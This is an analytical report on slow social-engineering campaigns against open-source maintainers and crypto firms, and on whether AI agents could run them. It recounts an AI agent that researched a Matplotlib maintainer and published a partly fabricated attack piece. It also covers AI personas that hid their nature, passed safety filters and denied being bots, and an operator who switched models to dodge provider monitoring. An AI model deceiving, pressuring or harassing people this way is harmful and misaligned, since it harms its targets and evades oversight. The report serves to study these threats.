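The attackers posed as the founder of a company whose branding they had copied, and invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, an office chat service. The workspace had channels where staff appeared to share LinkedIn posts, and what Saayman presumes were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a video call on Microsoft Teams with what looked like a group of people. A message said that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. Saayman assumed it was part of Teams and installed the supposed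 update, which gave the attackers control of the machine and the login details they needed to publish a release.

In the XZ case, the sockpuppets Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens put pressure on Collin, while the invented colleagues in the Slack workspace mostly made the company look busy. A language model could easily produce that sort of office chatter, but a couple of people could also have written it in an afternoon, and Saayman's description fits either explanation.

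Tan published a release for the first time about 17 months after submitting a first patch. The Axios attackers avoided that wait by taking over the computer of someone who already had the right to publish. Their method depended much less on patience than on the target being in a hurry. Willison, a programmer who joins a lot of meetings, admits to clicking "yes" to such prompts as fast as possible to avoid being late.

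### Borrowed faces and borrowed friendships

On 12 November 2026 the FBI described a scheme it calls FaceStealer. According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), the scheme brought in more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months.

The hackers start with the account of someone they have already robbed. They read the victim's old messages and write to the victim's contacts, suggesting a call to catch up or discuss an investment. The link leads to an imitation of Zoom or Teams, where the hackers play a video of the victim that they secretly recorded during an earlier fake call. The call then appears to have a sound problem, and the suggested "fix" installs malicious software. The hackers also record the new target for use in later calls. The FBI has found more than 900 such recordings.

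In the invented charity, Tom Pryce needed eleven months to gain the treasurer's trust. A FaceStealer target has often known the person on the screen for years, so the hackers don't have to build trust, only keep it for a few minutes. The FBI's account of an attack on a "significant open-source JavaScript library" earlier in 2026 closely resembles Saayman's. The FBI adds that the maintainer recognised at least one of the people on the call.

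The FBI says FaceStealer still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings of victims, although the full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the thefts to "Deepfake Video Calls". The hackers do make deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate real people, but mainly to impersonate well-known figures in the cryptocurrency business, whose pictures are easy to find. Deepfakes are most useful when the hackers have no recording of the person they want to imitate.

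### Five months inside Binance

Hackers combined several methods in the largest theft in this group, taking $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. US authorities blame a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's own report, which traces the attack back to June. An engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the passwords, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were.

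In September the attackers found another engineer, who was job hunting. A "project director" from a fake company contacted the engineer through a recruitment site. After several interviews and a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft began nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the first batch of money left in four minutes and the last almost four hours after the start. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The Justice Department (2026) later announced that it had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency.

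Deceiving the second engineer took at most a month of the five-month campaign. The attackers spent the rest of it breaking in, getting thrown out and finding another way back in.

### Six months with Drift Protocol

The approach to Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform that lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026, was much closer to the XZ campaign. According to Drift's statement, quoted in *'Six Months in the Making'* (Devitt, 2026), a group claiming to be a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a major conference in the autumn of 2025. Over the next six months, members of the group kept seeking out particular contributors in person at conferences in several countries.

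According to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the people posing as a trading firm took part in working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the platform. The deposit was less than 0.4% of what the attackers eventually took, and it helped the false firm earn trust, as 500 patches had done for Tan.

Drift is describing its own loss, so it has reason to stress how elaborate the deception was. But its wording is fairly careful. It says only that the conference meetings appear to have been "a targeted approach", and its outline is specific enough to take seriously.

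An AI agent could have handled the messages between conferences and probably some of the technical work, but it could not have met people in person. In the case that most resembles a slow campaign, the attackers chose face-to-face contact, the channel that is hardest to automate. They may have done so because people in the cryptocurrency business have learned to distrust strangers who exist only online.

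### What the attackers gained by waiting

| Operation | Deception before access | Time between access and theft | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | About 14 months | About 14 months until the backdoor | None known |
| Drift | About six months | Unclear | About $285 million |
| Binance | Several interviews within a month | Four to eight weeks | $6.3 billion |
| FaceStealer | A few messages and a call | In several cases, months to over a year | Over $400 million in 18 months |
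| Contagious Interview | A recruiter's approach and an interview | Varies | Over $10.5 million |
| Remote workers | An application and interviews | Wages start at once; any theft comes later | Nearly $800 million in 2024, by the Treasury's estimate |

False remote workers are paid for every month they stay. Tan, by contrast, worked for nothing and would have gained little if the project had collapsed. A false employee makes a profit even without a chance to steal, so the scheme can support thousands of people who may never betray anyone in a way their employer notices.

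In FaceStealer, the hackers who waited did so after they had gained access. In several cases they left wallets alone for anything from months to over a year, until there was more in them. The main danger was that the victim might find the malicious software or replace the computer. Keeping the software in place took very little effort, and the hackers didn't have to keep up a friendship with the victim, so AI agents would add little here.

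The attackers gained information from the delay at Binance. Their first break-in failed, but they learned from it whose computers mattered, and a few months later one engineer's job search gave them an opening. Nobody outside the group knows why they waited nine days at the end. They may have needed the time to prepare the theft.

The waiting itself built trust only in the Drift case. By the time the false trading firm asked for anything important, its requests would have looked routine to people who had worked with it for months. It is hard to say whether the firm needed all six months. Crowell & Moring comp ​ares the case with the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, where attackers posed as a known contact and sent a malicious file. The Binance hackers stole more than twenty times as much as the Drift hackers after one round of fake interviews, though they needed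 an engineer who happened to want a new job.

Judging by these figures, a very large theft doesn't seem to require patience. But the figures come almost entirely from operations that have already ended in a theft, an arrest or a dismissal. They may leave out false employees who do good work and haven't stolen anything yet, so the longest deceptions are probably missing most often.

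## Useful patches and pressure on open-source maintainers

The attackers who compromised the Axios package took over a maintainer's computer. The XZ attacker instead became a maintainer by building a good reputation and putting pressure on the person in charge. AI agents have now done some of both in public, though in separate cases, and neither agent seems to have been trying to take over a project.

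### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests to 95 projects within two weeks of creating a GitHub account. Maintainers merged several, including some in large projects such as Nx, a software build tool, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, an add-on for a popular JavaScript code checker. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, an article for the security company Socket, reports that the account did not disclose that an AI agent was using it.

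The agent then wrote to maintainers directly, citing its merged work as a reference and offering further services. Its consulting business had a professional-looking website and accepted cryptocurrency or ordinary money.

Gooding compares this with the XZ campaign because in both cases useful work came before the request. But Kai Gritun apparently wanted customers, and many honest freelancers find them the same way. Kai also made only about one proposal per project, while Tan spent more than two years mostly on one project. A maintainer who has seen one good patch from someone has no particular reason to share control of the project with them.

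But the pace of about seven pull requests a day was a choice. An operator could point the same kind of agent at one small project and slow it to Tan's four patches a week, which would make it look much less like a machine.

### How often maintainers accept agents' work

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and finds that maintainers merged 71.5% of them. OpenAI's Codex raised that average, since it wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests and had 82.6% merged. The figure was 43% for GitHub's Copilot and about 51% for all agents other than Codex combined. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) finds that, in the same collection, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. Many of Tan's patches to XZ only tidied documentation, so a slow campaign can use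 the kind of work that agents most easily get accepted.

These rates probably overstate how well a stranger would do, because many of the people who merged the changes had started the agent themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to speed up a program. Maintainers merged 57% of those that reached a decision. The study found that in nearly half of the merged attempts, a developer approved their own agent's work, often within an hour and without comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a package for displaying sound waves, merged one such change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store some data for reuse, but the new code never stored it.

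Outsiders did far worse, with maintainers rejecting 94% of the 47 changes from accounts with no listed connection to the project. However, 42 of these changes came from the official bot accounts of Copilot and another agent, Devin, so the maintainers could see that AI agents had submitted them, unlike with Kai Gritun's account, which had no such label.

Agents also do worse than people in like-for-like comparisons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons, which found that popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code did worse than others by the same developers in the same projects. Bad code only partly explains this. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections by hand and attributed only 35.7% to a visible failure by the agent. Another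 31.2% resulted from how the project organised its work, and the rest had no stated reason.

The result that matters most for a slow campaign comes from Qi and colleagues, who sorted the speed-up attempts by how many pull requests from the same agent the project had already merged.

| Earlier pull requests from this agent | New speed-ups accepted |
|---|---|
| Project had never seen the agent | 37% |
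| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

The study found no detectable effect from including tests or measurements. Changes that removed a larger share of old code did better, but the project's history with agents explained more of the difference in outcomes.

This result doesn't necessarily show that trust builds up over time, because "the same agent" here means a product like Copilot, not one persona with a name and a past. If a project's developers like Copilot, they will have merged a lot of its work before and will merge more now, even if their trust in it isn't growing. Still, the result fits earlier findings about people. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tsay and colleagues of about 660,000 pull requests, in which previous contact with the project helped a contributor more than including tests did.

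### From a merged patch to control of a project

A merge means only that somebody with authority found one change acceptable, and the change may still not work. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged speed-ups, 18 gave the promised gain, three gave a smaller one, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program handled inputs that its tests didn't cover. These changes in behaviour were presumably accidental, but a reviewer who misses an accidental change could miss a deliberate one too.

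A merged patch also gives the contributor no power over what gets merged next. That requires commit access, which is much harder to get than a merge. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) finds that even among accepted changes, those from established developers' agents reach a project's main branch, the central version of the code, at a much higher rate than those from occasional contributors' agents.

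No public report describes an AI persona becoming a maintainer of somebody else's established project. This is only limited reassurance, because most agent activity comes from accounts that nobody has marked as bots. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) describes a search that combined several detection methods and found 850,157 changes made with Claude Code. Looking up bot accounts alone would have found 3.3% of them. Most of the rest are probably the work of ordinary developers using the tool under their own names. But if somebody used such a tool to run a persona and removed the traces, neither count would include the persona's changes.

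In 2018, a newcomer with almost no track record could gain control of a popular package. Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, and no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the right to publish releases. After a few ordinary changes, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second, little-known package, which later delivered code designed to steal bitcoin from users of a wallet app called Copay. The handover took place around September, and other developers noticed the problem in November.

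An agent could easily have done the social part of that attack, which took only a polite email and a little maintenance work. Giving an unwanted package to a volunteer was normal, so Tarr wasn't being especially careless. Doing so would still be harmless for a package with no users.

The same approach was less likely to work by April 2024, weeks after the XZ backdoor was discovered. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted it to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without saying which, and to make them maintainers. They had hardly been involved in the project before, and the foundation did not give them what they asked for. Ginn and Arasaratnam noted in an alert about the emails that the senders' approach resembled Jia Tan's.

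In the mailing-list discussion that followed Freund's report of the XZ backdoor, Jacob Bachmeyer thought the resemblance was limited. Tan had contributed patches for a long time before asking for anything, whereas the OpenJS senders looked to him like common crooks who had seen a good idea and "do not have the patience" to carry it out.

If Bachmeyer is right, those attackers failed because they lacked a history of contributions. They needed perhaps a year of small, correct patches under one name, rather than better arguments. An agent can supply these with little effort, and Kai Gritun got several patches into well-known projects in a fortnight. Such a history doesn't guarantee promotion, since maintainers also look for judgement and staying power, and many capable contributors never get commit access. But a lack of history will become a less reliable way to spot an impostor.

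### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The second social tactic is pressure. MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request meant to make part of Matplotlib faster. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, closed it as a routine application of the project's rule on human involvement.

The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information, and wrote an article that used what it found to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice against AI. The agent made up some of the details, according to The Shamblog. In a second post, it listed what it had learned from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". Shambaugh describes the episode as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning someone who decides what gets into software that many others rely on.

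The attack doesn't seem to have gained the agent anything. The original proposal, the attack and the apology that followed all came within 59 hours.

The operator later came forward anonymously in a statement reprinted on The Shamblog, calling the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about it, and set its own reminders. Day to day, the operator sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", then left it running for days.

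The agent's instruction file was fairly tame. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but it also included an instruction not to be an asshole. It used none of the usual tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared or changed.

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator was behind it, and a 5% chance that there was no autonomous agent at all. Shambaugh argues that the long posts came too quickly for a human to have researched and written them by hand, and that their style was very different from the operator's. However, the operator is anonymous, and nobody else has seen the agent's full logs.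 One reader of the blog suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack's tone was so different from that of the agent's earlier posts.

It hardly matters to somebody planning a slow campaign which version is true, because either way software did the tedious work of researching one particular maintainer and turning the findings into a personal argument. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That weakens monitoring by the model's supplier, one of the few safeguards against a directed agent.

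The article was a clumsy way to apply pressure, though. It was long, public and insulting, and it appeared under the name of the account that wanted the favour, so it gave everyone at Matplotlib a good reason to distrust that account. The complainants who pressed Lasse Collin in 2022 kept their messages short and made requests on each other's behalf. Any current language model can write a mildly irritated email about a delayed patch, but MJ Rathbun lacked the judgement to see that a mild email, or none, would have served it better, and its instruction file discouraged such restraint.

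### Bug reports that nobody can keep up with

AI-written bug reports exhaust the same maintainers without anyone intending it. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), from the news site Axios, quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports of security flaws a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once. A report can take a maintainer two to eight hours, so a hundred would take one person between five and twenty working weeks.

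Many people who send the reports can't answer questions about them, because an AI system found the supposed flaw, and sometimes an agent submitted it too. The best-known victim is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) puts the earlier proportion at about one in six. In January 2026 Stenberg ended curl's rewards for reporting flaws, writing that the endless bad submissions took "a serious mental toll".

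Better models won't necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. Axios notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source packages, and later models are stronger. Each real flaw needs a fix, a test and a new release from the same few people, which is more work than the afternoon they lose to a false report.

Pull requests have also increased, though modestly. Afroz and colleagues projected the 2023 and 2024 activity of 294 widely used projects into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened. They found about 6.8% more pull requests than expected, which is fewer than two extra a week for the average project. The share that maintainers merged fell by only about 1% overall, but for people who contributed to a project just once, it was 18% lower than expected. The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in 2025. Even a small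 increase can be painful for maintainers if the extra pull requests are long and wrong.

An XZ-style takeover needs a maintainer who is too tired to turn down help. In 2022, Collin was already overloaded, and sockpuppets may have added to the pressure. Now a stream of bad reports from unconnected strangers may exhaust a maintainer without any effort from the attacker, who only has to be the one contributor who answers them sensibly. Afroz and colleagues quote a member of a mentors' mailing list who reported that several Python sub-organisations were taking the year off because of burnout.

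The flood also makes maintainers warier of strangers, and some projects have tightened their contribution rules in response. This should stop approaches like the one to OpenJS. But if maintainers trust a first patch from an unknown account less, they will rely more on long contribution records, which favors attackers who started building one early. An anonymous Reddit commenter quoted in the same study claims that some people are already building "realistic looking GitHub profiles" for supply-chain attacks. The commenter offered no evidence, and a well-made fake profile would be hard to tell from a keen beginner's.

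### How several false voices create a majority

A complaint about a slow maintainer seems more like a fact about the project when three different people make it than when one does, and sockpuppets exploit this. Solomon Asch studied a similar kind of group pressure in the 1950s. In his experiments, people had to answer an easy question about the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in about 32% of trials, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts. This dropped to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer.

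In a 1990 version of the experiment, people conformed in public 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, and 8% when it didn't. A fake account that poses as a fellow user of the software is therefore likely to influence a maintainer more than an obvious outsider would.

Groups of AI agents can also sway people's opinions. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents each. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. On factual questions, these participants changed their opinions faster and further than those who faced a mixed group, and they also quickly became more confident. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

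If that carries over to open-source projects, fake users should be more convincing when they report that a bug is breaking their work than when they argue that a maintainer ought to step down. Both kinds of message appeared in the XZ campaign.

When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that the agents were working together and held on to their original view more firmly. In another version of the experiment, the agents switched to the opposing side one after the other. This made some people more confident by the end, as though evidence had been building up, and made others suspect that somebody had arranged it. So a false majority can backfire, especially if its members all ask for the same thing in the same words. The participants spent about half an hour on the experiment and had nothing at stake, whereas a maintainer under pressure has a reputation to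 protect and other work waiting.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how the share of agents in a group affects whose wording spreads. People and agents described the same abstract shape to each other in random pairs for 40 rounds. When agents made up one-eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the people. At one-third, they supplied about 61% of the words that survived, and the people moved towards the agents more than the reverse, though the group as a whole agreed less. At three-quarters, the group again agreed strongly, but on the agents' wording.

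Nobody in this game was trying to deceive anyone, and agreeing on a name for a shape is very different from giving up control of a project. But the proportions are interesting because open-source discussions can be so small. An operator would need a huge number of accounts to make up a third of a large social network, but only two on a mailing list with four other active people.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes much bigger operations. A swarm, in the paper's sense, is a large set of AI personas that work towards one goal, remember what they have said, and adjust to how people react. In this report's terms, each persona is a sockpuppet run by an agent. Older networks of false accounts were fairly easy to catch because they repeated one script, and detection software looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Personas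 that write differently and post at different times would avoid this kind of detection. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to stay in communities for long periods and shift the discussion gradually. They contrast the "infinite, expendable machine time" of AI with the limited and emotionally taxing effort of people.

Most of this is a forecast. The article calls malicious swarms "an imminent development", and no measured case supports its claim that they could create an illusion of majority agreement within days. UBC's announcement of the article, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), likewise describes what such personas "could" do. In the field evidence that Schroeder and colleagues cite, Russia's false accounts on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the accounts' posts. The article attributes this to human labour and blunt messages,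 which language models would improve. That is plausible, but strangers online may simply not change many votes. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) was still proposing ways to define a swarm precisely enough to test what it does.

Elections are a poor guide to how maintainers respond to pressure, so weak results for mass persuasion don't rule out strong ones here. A propagandist has to persuade thousands of people who have other sources of information and little reason to listen, while someone targeting a software project has to persuade one maintainer. That maintainer reads every message as part of the job and may have no colleague to disagree openly, as the honest bystander did in Asch's experiments. In the only documented attempt by AI-run sockpuppets to pressure a real maintainer, AISI's test of July 2026, the maintainer refused.

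## How well AI builds personal trust over days and weeks

A maintainer who ignores pressure from strangers may still do a favour for a friend, which is roughly how Jia Tan and the invented Tom Pryce got their access. Researchers can't easily test whether an AI agent could earn that kind of trust, because they would have to deceive people for a long time about who they were talking to. The closest published experiment lasted a week.

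### Seven days with two strangers

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building part of a romance scam. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

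Both partners followed a seven-day agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic and allowed only text. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal job.

The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. Much stronger models have since replaced both. By default, a language model answers instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never writes first, so the researchers added software that split the agent's replies into short messages, inserted small typos, waited a few minutes before answering, took the agent offline at night and sent a friendly message if the conversation went quiet.

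On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform. The volunteers then rated both partners using items from three established questionnaires. The first measures trust in a particular person, scoring reliability and emotional trust separately. The second measures trust in online communication, and the third measures how connected people feel during a conversation.

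The 22 people who finished gave the AI a higher overall trust score. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.007). The AI did best on emotional trust and connection. It also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those gaps could easily be chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085). The uncertainty about reliability matters for a slow campaign against a software project, because Collin needed somebody who would keep doing the work more than he needed a confidant.

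The AI also got ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) to install its app, while the human got four (18%). How convincing this is depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so almost 20% of the time. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may also have preferred the productivity app.

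The most likely reason for the AI's success is that it paid more attention than the human partners, who had other things going on in their lives. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". As Gressel and colleagues point out, the human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice, so the experiment shows that an agent can beat briefly trained amateurs, but not whether it can beat professionals.

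The agent made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the apology. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to volunteers reinterpreting, in hindsight, oddities they had earlier explained away. That is probably part of it, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had evidently noticed something during the week, even though it hadn't stopped them from trusting the AI. Targets of a real campaign aren't told that one of their contacts is an AI, so they may never have a reason to reconsider the oddities.

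The experiment has other limits. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Nobody had money at stake. Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers probably knew more about technology than typical victims, so real victims might be easier to deceive. But both partners had introduced themselves as members of a university study team, which gave volunteers good reason to think an app they recommended was safe. People chatting with a stranger on a dating site don't have that reason.

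### What scam workers do all day

The same team interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia from which criminal groups run romance scams. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors whom the groups had forced to take part. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages:

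- **Hook.** Workers contact many people, for instance with a text that seems to have reached a wrong number. They find out each person's job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who is poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
- **Line.** Over weeks or months, workers make an invented person part of the target's daily routine. They mention investing only gradually, as something this person happens to be good at.
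- **Sinker.** Senior staff take over and steer the target to a fake investment site. It shows early gains, and the target can often withdraw a little real money, which makes the next and larger deposit seem safe.

The personas are ordinary and designed to attract few questions. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which are almost entirely typing. The paper's claim that 87% of scam labour is suitable for automation comes from this figure. The inference is reasonable, but the figure covers only one division and counts the people who do conversational work. It doesn't measure how well a model would do that work over several months.

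Better evidence that this work could be automated comes from how the compounds pass targets from one worker to another, which 127 of the 145 insiders described. The victim thinks they are talking to one person throughout, so the new worker has to continue from the chat history and the invented biography. If the new worker can do this without the victim noticing, the persona doesn't depend much on any individual worker, and a model could use the same notes.

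All 34 compound insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to change the tone of rough drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, or write a reply based on the whole conversation. Groups also used face-swapping software for short video calls when a victim wanted proof that the person was real. A few were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once.

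None of the insiders described an AI agent running the whole trust-building stage alone. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. They also expected people to keep doing the last stage, which is short and determines whether weeks of work succeed. A group might therefore automate nearly all the conversation and still have an experienced criminal ask for the money. The same division of labour would suit a slow campaign, where the final request also matters most.

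### Friendly messages don't set off filters

Companies that supply language models use filters to detect harmful conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 artificial romance-scam conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write the conversations because sending real victims' messages to outside companies would have been unethical. Each conversation covered seven days of the hook and line stages, before the scammer asks for money.

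The researchers report 0.0% detection, although the filters did flag some of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but when the researchers checked, every flag was for the wrong reason. In one case, the filter classed affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. It flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so it may have been detecting a real difference between the two. But the romance conversations ran to hundreds of messages, and one flagged message was enough for a conversation to count as flagged, so their length may explain the higher rate.

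Meta's filter caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which threaten people and demand money, but only 2% of the romance conversations. In the trust-building stage, these conversations contain compliments, questions about someone's day and sympathy after a bad week. The messages are harmless, as Tan's early patches were, so a filter that checks them one at a time has nothing to flag.

The models also never admitted to being bots in 300 answers. The researchers gave the persona's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each one five versions of "Are you a bot?", 20 times per version.

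### How long a changed opinion lasts

Much larger experiments have measured whether AI can change someone's opinion in a single conversation. They provide less evidence about trust, but their samples are big enough to give fairly precise estimates, and a few included follow-ups months later.

In an early and often-quoted debating experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent. This figure comes from systems-analysis.ru's *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a summary of the paper's 2025 published version. The summary also gives a figure of 81.2%, which is the same result expressed as odds, since 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. In an earlier draft of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 had no clear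 advantage without the personal information.

A far bigger set of experiments suggests that knowing the target matters less than that result implied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The best-performing version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Further training after a model was first built made much more difference, increasing its persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most effective instruction tested was to provide lots of facts and evidence, which made the model 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended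 to make them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the issues, prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

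The most important result for someone running a persona is that the AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write at roughly human length and speed. The debaters had received extra coaching by then. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

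An agent posing as Tom Pryce has to accept the same limits, because people would soon suspect a retired bookkeeper who answered every message within a second with 300 words. So a persona in a text chat mostly can't use the persuasive advantage found in these experiments, although it would still help in a long email or a detailed technical proposal. The agent in the seven-day experiment also sent short messages slowly, and people still trusted it more than the human, apparently because it was attentive.

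How far a conversation shifts people's attitudes also may not predict how far it shifts their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no such link, although conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give away part of a £1 bonus. Those are real actions, but signing a petition or giving up 40p is a much smaller commitment than sharing control of a software project.

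Most of the effect on opinions fades. Researchers contacted participants again in several of these experiments:

| What the AI tried to change | Time until the follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% of the original effect |
| Political opinions, 2026 | Five to ten months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |
| Donations to charity, 2026 | About four and a half months | No detectable effect |

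Human persuaders did no better. Their effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements persisted after two weeks and had, if anything, grown. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant after two outliers were removed.

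The decay is less of a problem for a slow campaign, because a persona that writes every few days doesn't need the effect of one conversation to last ten months. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. They also note that their participants were talking to strangers, and that AI's advantage may not extend to competing with someone the target already knows and trusts. In the XZ case, the attacker had no such competitor, because nobody else held a position of trust like Collin's.

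### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They didn't tell the users or the moderators, so the users, unlike volunteers in an experiment, didn't know that anyone was studying them.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. One model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. Models then wrote sixteen possible replies, another model ran a tournament to choose the best, and the software posted the winner after a random delay.

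Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Excluding posts that had since disappeared, the researchers calculated that tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the forum's human users. Untailored comments did almost as well, at 17%, which again suggests that personal information adds little. The comparison with human users somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because ordinary users rarely write sixteen drafts and post the best one.

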